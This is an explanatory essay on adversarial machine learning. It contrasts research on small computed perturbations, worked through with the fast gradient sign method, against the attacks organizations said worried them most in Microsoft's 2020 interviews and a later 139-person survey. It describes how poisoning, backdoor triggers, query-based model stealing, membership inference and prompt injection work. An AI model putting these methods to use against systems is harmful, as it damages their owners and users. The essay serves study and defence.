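# Why organizations ranked model theft, data leakage and supply-chain compromise above adversarial perturbations

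## The attacks in question and why research concentrated on small perturbations

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. From about 2014, its best-known research dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by small, computed changes, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph, that make a model give a wrong answer. The organizations that run these systems mostly worried about other attacks. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 of them which single attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoned training data, six chose a stolen model and two chose adversarial examples.

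### What each attack does and when it strikes

A model is first trained and then used. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, until its answers fit a set of example data. In use, people or programs send it new inputs and it returns predictions. Both stages depend on ordinary infrastructure, including servers, passwords, files and third-party software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST that shares its title with the 2020 interviews, sorts attacks partly by stage. Most of the definitions here follow it.

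In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or its labels to make the model perform worse or behave the way the attacker wants. A spammer who opens a few hundred mail accounts and marks his own junk as "not spam" is poisoning any filter that learns from those clicks.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a face-recognition door lock might work normally except that it also opens for anyone wearing a particular pair of yellow glasses. The attacker usually needs access to the training data to plant the behaviour, and later to an input to supply the trigger.

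In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong while in use. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. Evasion predates the deep-learning boom. Vassilev and colleagues trace demonstrations against linear spam filters back to 2004.

Other attacks in use target secrets. Model stealing means copying a model's function by querying it, or taking the model itself without permission. A competitor might send a house-price website 50,000 addresses, record the estimates and train its own model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, a routine technique that becomes disputed when the other model's owner forbids it. A thief could also get the whole model by copying its weights file from a server, which is an attack on the infrastructure.

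Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients of its HIV clinic, an insurer who can tell that a man's record was in the training data learns his diagnosis. Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the model's outputs. For instance, an attacker could recover a recognizable portrait of an employee from an office's face-recognition system.

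Supply-chain compromise is an attack through the outside data, code, pretrained models or services from which a system is built. For example, a free model downloaded from a public site may run an attacker's program when the file is opened. A downloaded model that contains a backdoor counts as both a backdoor attack and a supply-chain attack, which matters when a survey allows only one answer. Prompt injection came later, with language models, and happens while the model is in use. Text in the model's input, such as a line in an incoming email, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

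Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks on the platforms that host models, leaving them to the existing taxonomies of traditional cybersecurity. Their taxonomy of the research field therefore omits much of what an organization might mean by "someone stole our model."

### The norm-bounded attack, worked through

The research that made the field famous studied one narrow form of evasion. Take an input x with its correct label y, say a photograph of a panda and the word "panda". Let L be the model's loss, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying small itself:

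maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and ε is a limit the researcher fixes in advance. Three measures are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, which in an image is a pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The ℓ0 measure counts how many features changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A researcher who picks ℓ∞ and ε = 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than 0.1.

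*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why so small a change can matter. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is w·x. Adding a perturbation δ to the input makes the score w·x + w·δ, and the attacker controls only the last term. If no feature can change by more than ε (an ℓ∞ limit), the attacker raises the score most by moving every feature by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each feature then adds ε times the size of its weight, so with n features and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

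Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight has size 0.01, and ε is 0.1. The score can shift by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, though no feature moves by more than 0.1. If the model accepts any input that scores above zero, changing each feature in the direction that lowers the score can take an input from 0.5 to −0.5 and reverse the decision. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because their positive and negative effects mostly cancel. The computed shift also grows with the number of features even when ε stays the same, so it would be 10 for 10,000 features, and photographs have far more features than that.

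A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating it as if it were, close to x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input then plays the part of the weights, since it gives for each pixel the direction in which a nudge raises the loss. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in that direction:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The method needs only one backward pass through the network, the computation that training already uses, to find the perturbation. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, it made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, change its label for a picture from panda to gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the picture.

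With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard public set of handwritten digits, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A stronger network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is a visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and that people can easily read the altered ones. They also tried training networks on randomly perturbed digits, but this hardly helped, and those networks still got 86% to 90% of the digits with computed perturbations wrong.

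The arithmetic is exact for a linear model, but it is much less clear whether it explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an input and its adversarial neighbour lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. It found that they did not, and that the network was less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. So the attack works, but perhaps not for the reason its inventors gave. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features which do not match human perception.

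These attacks require a good deal of access to the model. They are gradient-based, meaning that they use the model's derivatives to compute which change does the most harm, and an exact gradient requires the weights. Researchers call an attacker who knows everything about the system "white-box". Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption and justify it as a test against the worst case. An attacker without the weights can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from the confidence scores it returns. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real target.

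### Why the setting drew so many researchers

Vassilev and colleagues put the literature on adversarial machine learning at more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024, covering every kind of attack. The evidence for the share devoted to small perturbations is rougher. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found the same norm-bounded rules described above in well over fifty recent papers on defences. Five years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and judged that robustness against such attacks still dominated it.

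Small perturbations appealed to researchers largely because the problem is precisely defined. Once ε and the norm are fixed, success can be measured by "robust accuracy", the percentage of test examples that a model still classifies correctly after the worst allowed change. Anyone can compute it on public image datasets such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compare the result with earlier ones. Images also suit the mathematics because pixel values vary continuously, so gradient methods apply to them directly, whereas words and program code are discrete.

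The norm limit also settles the correct label for an altered image. If a change is too small to turn a 3 into a 7, the altered image is still a 3, and no human has to check it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this makes evaluation automatic near the labelled examples, but that no similar method exists for other possible inputs. Software tools made the research easier still. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents the fast gradient sign method as a single function call.

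*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) attributes this focus partly to the habits of machine learning research. The field had made some of its biggest advances through common tasks, datasets and benchmarks, so its researchers treated security as another benchmark and ran competitions in which attackers earned points for lowering robust accuracy and defenders for keeping it up. Complete commercial systems were also hard to obtain, and Al-Maliki and colleagues give the shortage of published end-to-end systems as one reason researchers studied models in isolation, hoping that solutions would later scale up.

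Many researchers studied small perturbations to solve a scientific puzzle, not to stop criminals. They wanted to know how a network could classify new photographs well and yet fail on near-copies of them. Stranger still, the same altered image often fooled networks of different designs that had trained on different subsets of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had learned something that worked on naturally occurring data, but not the concepts behind the labels. They also reduced errors by adding adversarial examples to training. One MNIST network's error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version's error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

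### Few attackers have to stay inside the limit

The main early objection came partly from inside the house, since Goodfellow was also a co-author of the Gilmer paper. Gilmer and colleagues asked for a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and then went looking for real systems that would fit the usual one. They sorted attackers by what they may feed to the model:

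| What the attacker may supply | A case that fits |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| A given input, changed freely as long as its content survives | A pirated boxing match, cropped to slip past a copyright detector |
| Any input that looks ordinary to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both camera and guards |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
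| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The norm-bounded attack is the closest match to the empty first row, but still a poor one. A person would barely notice an image shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift is large by any of the usual norms.

The standard example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Either is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to handle a missing one anyway.

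Gilmer and colleagues backed the argument with a small experiment on MNIST. The strongest defence then known had withstood many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They ignored the limit and altered only the unimportant background pixels, which left the digit legible but reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six queries and no access to weights or training data. In the simplest attack, which they call the test set attack, the attacker changes nothing and relies on the model's ordinary mistakes. Defences that gain robustness by sacrificing accuracy on unaltered images, as many do, make this attack easier.

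One reasonable defence of the norm-bounded setting is that it began as a test bed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it was intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018 this had not happened. The best solutions were trained directly against the metric and seemed not to generalize to other threat models. Al-Maliki and colleagues reported the same disappointment in 2023, after a decade of work.

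The other argument for the setting is that it gives a lower bound on what attackers can do. Anyone free to submit any image can also submit a slightly altered one, so a model that fails inside the limit is at least as weak against attackers with more freedom. This argument is sound, but a model that passes may still fail against attacks outside the limit, such as the bag over the stop sign. Even inside the limit, a pass is doubtful, because the attack algorithms find only an approximately worst change and so tend to make defences look stronger than they are. By mid-2018, later work had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

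Goodfellow partly dissented in the paper itself. He thought the share of inputs on which a model errs was the wrong thing to measure, because a security flaw is worse when an attacker can find it easily, repeat it at will and reuse it on other models, and gradient-based errors have all of these properties. He is probably right, and that is a reason to study deliberate attackers, but it hardly justifies limiting them to a small ε.

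Evtimov and colleagues added evidence from inside working products, which the argument had lacked. The team, most of them at Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. They concluded that the most studied kind of adversarial example was not a significant concern for real deployments, since most relevant attackers either cannot make such fine changes to the input or need not limit themselves to them. They also concluded that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to stop. These conclusions are testimony from informed insiders rather than a measurement, because the team does not name the product or count the flaws.

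The weaknesses they describe were often in the program logic that combined several models' outputs. If one model fails to reject an invalid input, the models after it have to process data outside the range they were built for. Their odd behaviour can then reveal information that helps an attacker search for a better input, and in the worst case the whole system fails. Making each model more accurate does not fix this. Fixes were also slow, because other code depended on the old model's outputs and operators had to keep old versions running beside new ones while data from the new version accumulated.

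Some of the findings favoured the defenders. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with full knowledge of the software and weights, so a system that stops answering after several bad inputs gains real protection. Physical adversarial objects fooled the model in some video frames but not in others. Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging defences by how much work they create for an attacker relative to what the attacker stands to gain, as security engineers have long judged locks and passwords.

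They also observed that designers of these systems preferred to rely on keeping the design secret. That protects against evasion only as long as the secret holds, because the most efficient way to compute an adversarial example is to use gradients calculated from the model's actual weights. A company that guards against model theft is therefore also guarding against some evasion, because anyone who steals the weights gains the white-box access assumed in most of the perturbation research.

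## Microsoft's 2020 interviews with 28 organizations

Kumar and colleagues, a team of eight at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations about how they protected their machine-learning products, whereas Evtimov and colleagues studied such products from the inside. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), which reports interviews with industry professionals, is the most recent study to follow the Microsoft team's example.

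### Who answered

Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were smaller. Ten worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare, four in government, two in consulting and two in banking. The others were a publisher, a food processor, a translation service, and one organization each in agriculture, urban planning and social media analytics. Kumar and colleagues count 22 of the 28 as working in security-sensitive fields.

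Microsoft's researchers chose only organizations that had already invested a good deal in machine learning. They admit that the sample leaned towards security-sensitive work, included no startups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. They do not explain how they recruited the organizations.

At each organization, Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. In some organizations these two worked on different teams, and in others one person did both jobs. Sixteen organizations built their models with public frameworks such as TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, and ten used machine learning as a service from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Only two built their systems from scratch.

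### One vote each

The interviewers walked respondents through a ready-made list of attacks, from which they could pick only the one that would affect their organization most. The list came from Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue that Microsoft had drawn up with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. It describes eleven attacks:

| Attack | What the 2019 list meant by it | Votes |
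|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminating a model during training | 10 |
| Model stealing | Recreating a model by querying it | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovering private data behind a model through queries | 4 |
| Backdoored ML | A malicious supplier trains a model that misbehaves on a secret trigger | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Stealthily altering an input to get a desired answer | 2 |
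| Physical adversarial examples | Doing the same with real objects, such as printed eyewear | 0 |
| Reprogramming | Making a model do a job its owner never intended | 0 |
| Malicious ML provider | A supplier recovers the customer's training data | 0 |
| ML supply chain | Tampering with a ready-made model that others download | 0 |
| Software dependencies | Exploiting an ordinary bug in the code a model runs on | 0 |

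Some respondents explained their choice. A financial technology company that used models to recommend products worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay", the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had corrupted. A bank wanted to protect "client info, employee info used in ML models" but had no plan for doing so. A large retailer ran a proprietary algorithm and thought it would be "worrisome if someone can reverse engineer it". Physical adversarial examples interested people but got no votes, perhaps because none of the organizations had physical products such as cars or drones.

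Kumar and colleagues' table contradicts their statement that organizations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy. Model inversion and membership inference got seven votes together, while poisoning got ten. Adding the six votes for model stealing would bring the total to 13, but the retailer's worry about model stealing was intellectual property, not privacy.

The question covered how much damage an attack would do but not how likely it was, although Kumar and colleagues treat risk elsewhere in the paper as a combination of the two. A respondent could therefore sensibly name poisoning as the worst attack on the list while thinking it would never happen. One security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," and thought adversarial machine learning looked futuristic by comparison. Neither malware nor spearphishing (deceptive email aimed at a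 particular person) was on the list, so the analyst could not vote for either.

### What the numbers can support

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations. The table that sorts organizations by field also adds up to 29, with 23 in security-sensitive work compared with 22 in the text. The tables for size and for ways of building models add up to 28. Two of the tables may include a twenty-ninth organization by mistake. Or two colleagues in one organization may have picked different attacks, and another organization may have belonged to two fields. Either way the effect is small, since ten votes are 35.7% of 28 and 34.5% of 29.

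The paper's most quoted figure is also inconsistent. The introduction gives the number of organizations without the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems as 25 of 28. The findings give it as 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. The accompanying table also has 22 "no" answers and three "yes" answers, but to a slightly different question, whether the organization secures its systems today. The larger figure seems to count the three missing answers as "no". The 22 clear "no" answers are still a large majority of the 28 organizations, though 79% rather than the 89% implied by the introduction.

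The small sample matters more. Suppose, generously, that the 28 were a random draw from all organizations with mature machine learning. An exact 95% confidence interval then gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with the count:

| Votes out of 28 | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (poisoning) | 35.7% | 18.6% to 55.9% |
| 2 (adversarial examples) | 7.1% | 0.9% to 23.5% |
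| 0 (for instance, supply chain) | 0% | 0% to 12.3% |

Even if one in eight organizations feared supply-chain attacks most, a sample of this size could plausibly have missed all of them.

The overlap between the first two intervals does not settle whether poisoning really came ahead of adversarial examples. A direct comparison uses only the 12 votes for either attack. If organizations were equally likely to choose either one, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. The same test on poisoning and model stealing, which split 10 to 6, gives about 45%. The interviews are therefore fair evidence that more organizations put poisoning first than adversarial examples, but almost no evidence that more put it ahead of theft. The 4% figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the sample was not random and the test compares the attacks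 with the most and fewest votes, among those that got any, a pair chosen after seeing the results.

The way the list divides attacks also affects their ranking. A respondent who feared leaked training data had three options, while poisoning was a single broad one. Grouping the votes by kind of attack partly corrects for this. Attacks on training (poisoning and backdoors) then have 14 votes, attacks on the privacy of training data seven, model stealing six and adversarial perturbations two. Perturbations stay at the bottom however the votes are grouped, because their physical version got no votes.

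Each organization could give only one answer, so the table counts first choices and is not really a ranking of the eleven attacks, although later writers often treat it as one. The organizations that chose another attack might all have put adversarial examples second, or all put them last.

### What respondents thought they were choosing

The supply chain's zero votes look odd next to the four for backdoored models, because Kumar and colleagues cite the same paper, BadNets (2017), as their example of both attacks. Its title includes the words "machine learning model supply chain". BadNets describes a classifier for US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it.

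The 2019 list distinguishes supply-chain attacks from backdoor attacks. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a published model that many people download. The list's example is a public collection of models for Caffe, an image-recognition framework, in which one model did not match its published checksum (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file) and 22 had no checksum. In a backdoor attack, the customer outsources some or all of the training to a malicious party. But the backdoor entry begins by likening the attack to a supply-chain attack, and the four organizations that chose it were choosing an attack through an outside supplier. The lack of votes for the option called "supply chain" therefore does not show that nobody feared such an attack.

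The list also used "software dependencies" in a narrow sense. Its example was an attacker who sends a corrupt image to trigger a bug, such as a buffer overflow (data spilling past the memory set aside for it), and cause a misclassification. Someone worried about a malicious package in a software update might not have thought this option described their concern.

On the list, model stealing meant copying a model by querying it. No option plainly described an intruder breaking into a server and copying the weights file or the training data, though respondents may have had that in mind. When Kumar and colleagues tried out the 2019 list on Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners, software developers and lawyers often translated its attacks into familiar ones such as data exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organization's network. If the people interviewed in 2020 did the same, some of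 their votes for model stealing and the privacy attacks were about ordinary theft.

This makes one pattern in the results hard to trust. The 2019 list marks which attacks break the traditional rules of access, for example because a trusted supplier abuses its position. Of the 29 votes, 25 went to attacks marked as breaking none, which an attacker can carry out by using the system as any customer would. Many organizations probably took "model stealing" to mean someone breaking in to take the model, so the votes are weak evidence that they mostly feared their own users.

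The poisoning votes have a different problem, because some of the ten may owe more to a reminder of Microsoft's chatbot Tay than to any assessment of the respondents' own training data. The 2019 list illustrates poisoning with Tay, which had embarrassed Microsoft, and with an experiment on a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. In that experiment, malicious samples amounting to 8% of the data changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that poisoning came first partly because of Tay's cultural significance. If the interviewers used the examples on their list, Microsoft staff reminded people of Tay just before asking what they feared.

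Evasion may have received fewer votes because of its label. The list illustrates the attack with noise added to an X-ray, manipulated characters in a text for translation, and a sound recording that a computer transcribes as something else. The 2020 table cites the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the fast gradient sign method. Ten of the organizations worked in cybersecurity, where companies commonly use models to detect malware and criminals try every day to evade them, so one would expect the sample to overstate the fear of evasion. But a malware analyst could easily have taken "adversarial examples" to mean attacks like those on the list, and not disguised malware. The two votes are thus better evidence about computed perturbations than about evasion in general.

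### Who would do the work

All 28 organizations told Kumar and colleagues that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business. Only six, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it, and only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Most of the votes therefore came from organizations that knew little about the attacks they were choosing among and were not ready to assign staff to defend against them.

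Many security analysts expected the algorithms in TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch to be secure against adversarial manipulation because they assumed that companies such as Google and Facebook had tested them. Of the three frameworks, only TensorFlow offered consolidated guidance on conventional attacks and links to tools for testing against adversarial ones. Organizations that used machine learning as a service held the provider responsible for this security, and one said it expected "robust algorithms and platforms."

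This trust may also help explain the zeros at the bottom of the table. Twenty-six of the 28 organizations built on outside frameworks or services, so nearly all were exposed to faults in someone else's code. But people who believe their supplier has taken care of security have little reason to name the supplier as their greatest danger.

Interviewees also did not know what to expect once an attack succeeded. One engineer accepted that any system could be fooled, but wanted to know how confident the model would be and what the worst possible outcome was.

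### How others retold the result

Other publications overstated the finding about poisoning. A week before Kumar and colleagues presented their paper at an IEEE security workshop on 21 May 2020, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) described "most organizations" as clustered around poisoning, though the figure was ten of 28. In June, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cited the interviews as showing that companies were "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance test, and the difference between poisoning and model stealing would not have been statistically significant.

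*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) concentrated its questionnaire on the six attacks that got any votes in the 2020 table. That was a reasonable way to keep the survey short, but the 139 respondents were not asked to rate supply-chain attacks or software dependencies under those names. Any doubt about what the zeros in the 2020 table meant therefore also applies to this survey's choice of attacks.

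The figure of 25 out of 28 was the most widely repeated. Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, gives it as 89%, and Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, rounds it to almost 90%. Anderson, who worked at Microsoft, also wrote that when his colleagues attacked the company's own machine-learning systems as an exercise, they learned that traditional measures such as access control and permissions were still the most important protection. That finding agrees better with the analyst who worried about spearphishing than with the vote.

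### The call for a catalogue and MITRE ATLAS

Kumar and colleagues used the interviews to seek researchers' help in revising the Security Development Lifecycle, the routines Microsoft and many other companies use to find flaws while writing software, so that it would cover machine learning. One gap they identified was the lack of a shared record of attacks on machine learning. For conventional intrusions, security teams already had ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organization. Each entry describes a technique, the groups known to use it and ways to detect it. Kumar and colleagues proposed extending ATT&CK and asked researchers to register new attacks on machine learning there, so that analysts would find both kinds in one place.

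They had some evidence of demand for such guidance. In February 2019 the market research firm Gartner published its first report on adversarial machine learning, which advised companies to prepare for data corruption, model theft and adversarial samples. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes Gartner's prediction from that October that through 2022 these three would feature in 30% of "all AI cyberattacks". MITRE repeated the prediction without the word "AI", which made it a far stronger claim about 30% of all cyberattacks.

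The catalogue came out in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE and Microsoft produced it with 11 other organizations, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage of an intrusion. Microsoft justified it by citing the 25 organizations that lacked tools to secure their machine learning systems. It aimed the matrix at security analysts, who had told its interviewers that the subject looked futuristic.

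By then, Microsoft's investigators had found that attackers combined phishing and movement through a network with techniques aimed at the model. They had also found that stealing a model was usually a step towards evading it. If such attacks are typical, respondents to the 2020 question had to choose between parts of the same attack, and an organization that voted for model stealing could have been worried about the same intruder as one that voted for adversarial examples.

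Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, said in MITRE's announcement that people often overstated the risks of AI. He recalled a power industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries, and said that AI was not usually an adversary's first way in.

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* warns users that it is not a guide to which attacks deserve most attention. In 2021 it became MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). The version launched that June had 16 tactics (the attacker's goals), 30 techniques and 13 case studies, some of them of evasion (MITRE, 2021). By November 2025 it had grown to 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. The number of case studies is a poor measure of criminal attacks, because MITRE includes realistic demonstrations by researchers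 and security teams as well as attacks observed in the wild.

ATLAS draws a good deal on the ordinary security that the 2020 list left out. MITRE took 14 of the 16 tactics in ATLAS's first version directly from ATT&CK.

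## Whether later surveys found the same ranking

The largest check on the Microsoft result is a questionnaire that Grosse and colleagues gave to 139 practitioners. They recruited people through their own contacts and by messaging members of online machine-learning communities, and did not pay them. Most respondents (82%) knew machine learning, but only about a third reported knowledge of security. About one in ten worked in IT security, whereas ten of the 28 organizations in Microsoft's study were in the security business. Up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, which would be a large share for a survey of industry.

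*Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter workshop paper that presents the same 139 answers, so the two papers count as one survey.

### Concerns before anyone named an attack

The first question was about the most pressing security challenges in respondents' daily work and their organization's AI systems. It came before any mention of a particular attack, so respondents had no list to choose from and had not been reminded of Tay. Two of the researchers then tagged each answer with its themes and counted the tags they agreed on. One answer could get several tags.

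| Theme | Tags | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 52 | Data security in general (17), sensitive data (17), leaks (11) |
| Security unrelated to machine learning | 35 | User access control, flaws in open-source packages |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 | Poisoning (7), evasion (3), model stealing (1), the rest unspecific |
| Security within the organization | 20 | Explaining risks to others (8), protecting intellectual property (7) |
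| Privacy | 16 | Privacy in general (10), compliance with the law (6) |
| Machine learning itself | 10 | Explaining a model's decisions, data that changes over time |

Attacks on machine learning make up about one in seven of these tags, although the question was about AI systems. One respondent said that traditional attacks also work against AI and still seemed the most common, while evasion and poisoning were rarer. The analyst who worried about spearphishing had told Microsoft's interviewers much the same.

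The data category is hard to interpret because "data security" could mean protecting records from theft, protecting training data from tampering, or keeping data accurate. Grosse and colleagues also point out that almost any attack on machine learning can be described as an attack through data. But the 11 tags for leaks are fairly clear, and they outnumber the seven for poisoning.

Model stealing received only one mention. However, seven people worried about intellectual property, and some of them may have been thinking of their models rather than their code or data. If all seven meant models, theft would have eight mentions, one more than poisoning.

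One respondent raised the open-source supply chain unprompted, citing NPM, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and Log4J, a widely used logging library in which a severe flaw came to light in December 2021. "Supply chain" had received no votes in 2020. The researchers classified the answer as ordinary security, and the respondent would probably have done the same.

### Ratings that fell with the order of the questions

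Respondents then read short descriptions of attacks, without their names, and used a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant" to rate how relevant each was to their work. They could also answer that they did not know or did not understand. The researchers started from the six attacks that got votes in 2020 but merged two to avoid confusion, so they did not ask about model inversion separately. They added an impossible attack, in which training data deletes the finished model, to check whether people were paying attention.

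The table lists the attacks in the order respondents saw them. The last two columns count the people who wrote a reason for their rating.

| Attack | Average rating | Reasons why it was relevant | Reasons why it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 69 | 51 |
| Evasion | 1.99 | 54 | 49 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Impossible attack | 0.26 | not analysed | not analysed |
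| Membership inference | 1.71 | 45 | 45 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 45 | 40 |

Grosse and colleagues write in their main text that these ratings confirm Microsoft's finding about poisoning, but they are more cautious in their appendix. Poisoning scored higher than every other attack, and its margin over evasion just reached the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). But the researchers had not been able to randomize the order of the attacks, and they suspected that respondents simply got tired.

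The table supports that suspicion. With the impossible attack excluded, no rating is higher than the one before it, and the number of people who gave a reason falls from 120 for poisoning to 85 for model stealing.

The scoring probably made this worse. For every attack except poisoning, the ratings have a standard deviation above 1.5, which is impossible with only four consecutive values. The averages must therefore include an evidently low number that the researchers assigned to missing ratings. A respondent who stopped answering halfway would then have lowered the averages for later attacks without considering those attacks less relevant.

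Among people who gave a reason, the percentages for each attack are much closer together. For poisoning, 58% argued that the attack was relevant to them, compared with 53% for model stealing, 52% for evasion and 50% for membership inference.

Poisoning also leads evasion in the unprompted answers, seven to three, and those answers do not have this problem. But if people were equally likely to name either one, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

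Evasion came second in the ratings, although only two organizations had chosen adversarial examples in 2020. Its lead over the attacks below it is not statistically significant, but it clearly did not come last. The survey described evasion as using "specially crafted inputs that lead to wrong predictions", which covers disguised malware as well as computed perturbations. This fits the suspicion that the label "adversarial examples" held down the vote in 2020. The change of format could also explain the higher ranking, because respondents could now rate evasion as relevant without giving up their vote for another attack.

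Criminals have the most obvious reason to practise evasion in IT security. The 15 respondents from IT security companies rated it at 2.73, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but even they rated poisoning and backdoors higher, at 3.0 each.

### Why respondents accepted or dismissed an attack

The most common argument for worrying about poisoning was that it fitted the respondent's own application (10 replies). One person who used AI for security wrote that tampering with training data was among the best ways to evade the system. Others feared bad decisions or runaway spending. The most common argument against was that outsiders had no access to the training data (14 replies). One respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organization ran itself.

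Respondents who thought evasion relevant mostly cited worse model performance (11). Six of them did not consider it a security matter, and one suggested that it might just be overfitting, where a model has learned its training data too closely. Among those who thought evasion irrelevant, 11 said an attacker could not reach the inputs. Five others gave reasons about their training data, so they had apparently misunderstood the description.

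Twenty-one people in the survey were concerned about membership inference because it would amount to a data breach, and no other argument about any attack came up as often. A few had commercial worries, such as clients learning about their competitors. Nine of those who were not worried said their data was not sensitive.

People's views on model stealing depended on how valuable their models would be to others. Eight people feared losing intellectual property and five feared helping a competitor. But 13 said the attack did not fit their use of machine learning, for instance because an outsider would not know how to interpret the model's output. Three said their models changed too often to be worth copying.

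These reasons show that people understood "relevant" differently. Some judged how much harm an attack would do and others judged whether anyone could carry it out, so two people could agree about an attack and still rate it differently.

### What respondents had seen happen

Grosse and colleagues also asked whether respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) had, eight of them more than four times, and each could describe the most severe case. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the organization's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

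That leaves five attacks on machine learning, three by evasion and two by poisoning. In one evasion case, users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job searches. The other two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One poisoning case was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

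Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. The respondent mentioned this under membership inference, but it is much closer to evasion. None of the evasion cases that look deliberate required gradients or a limit on the size of the change to the input.

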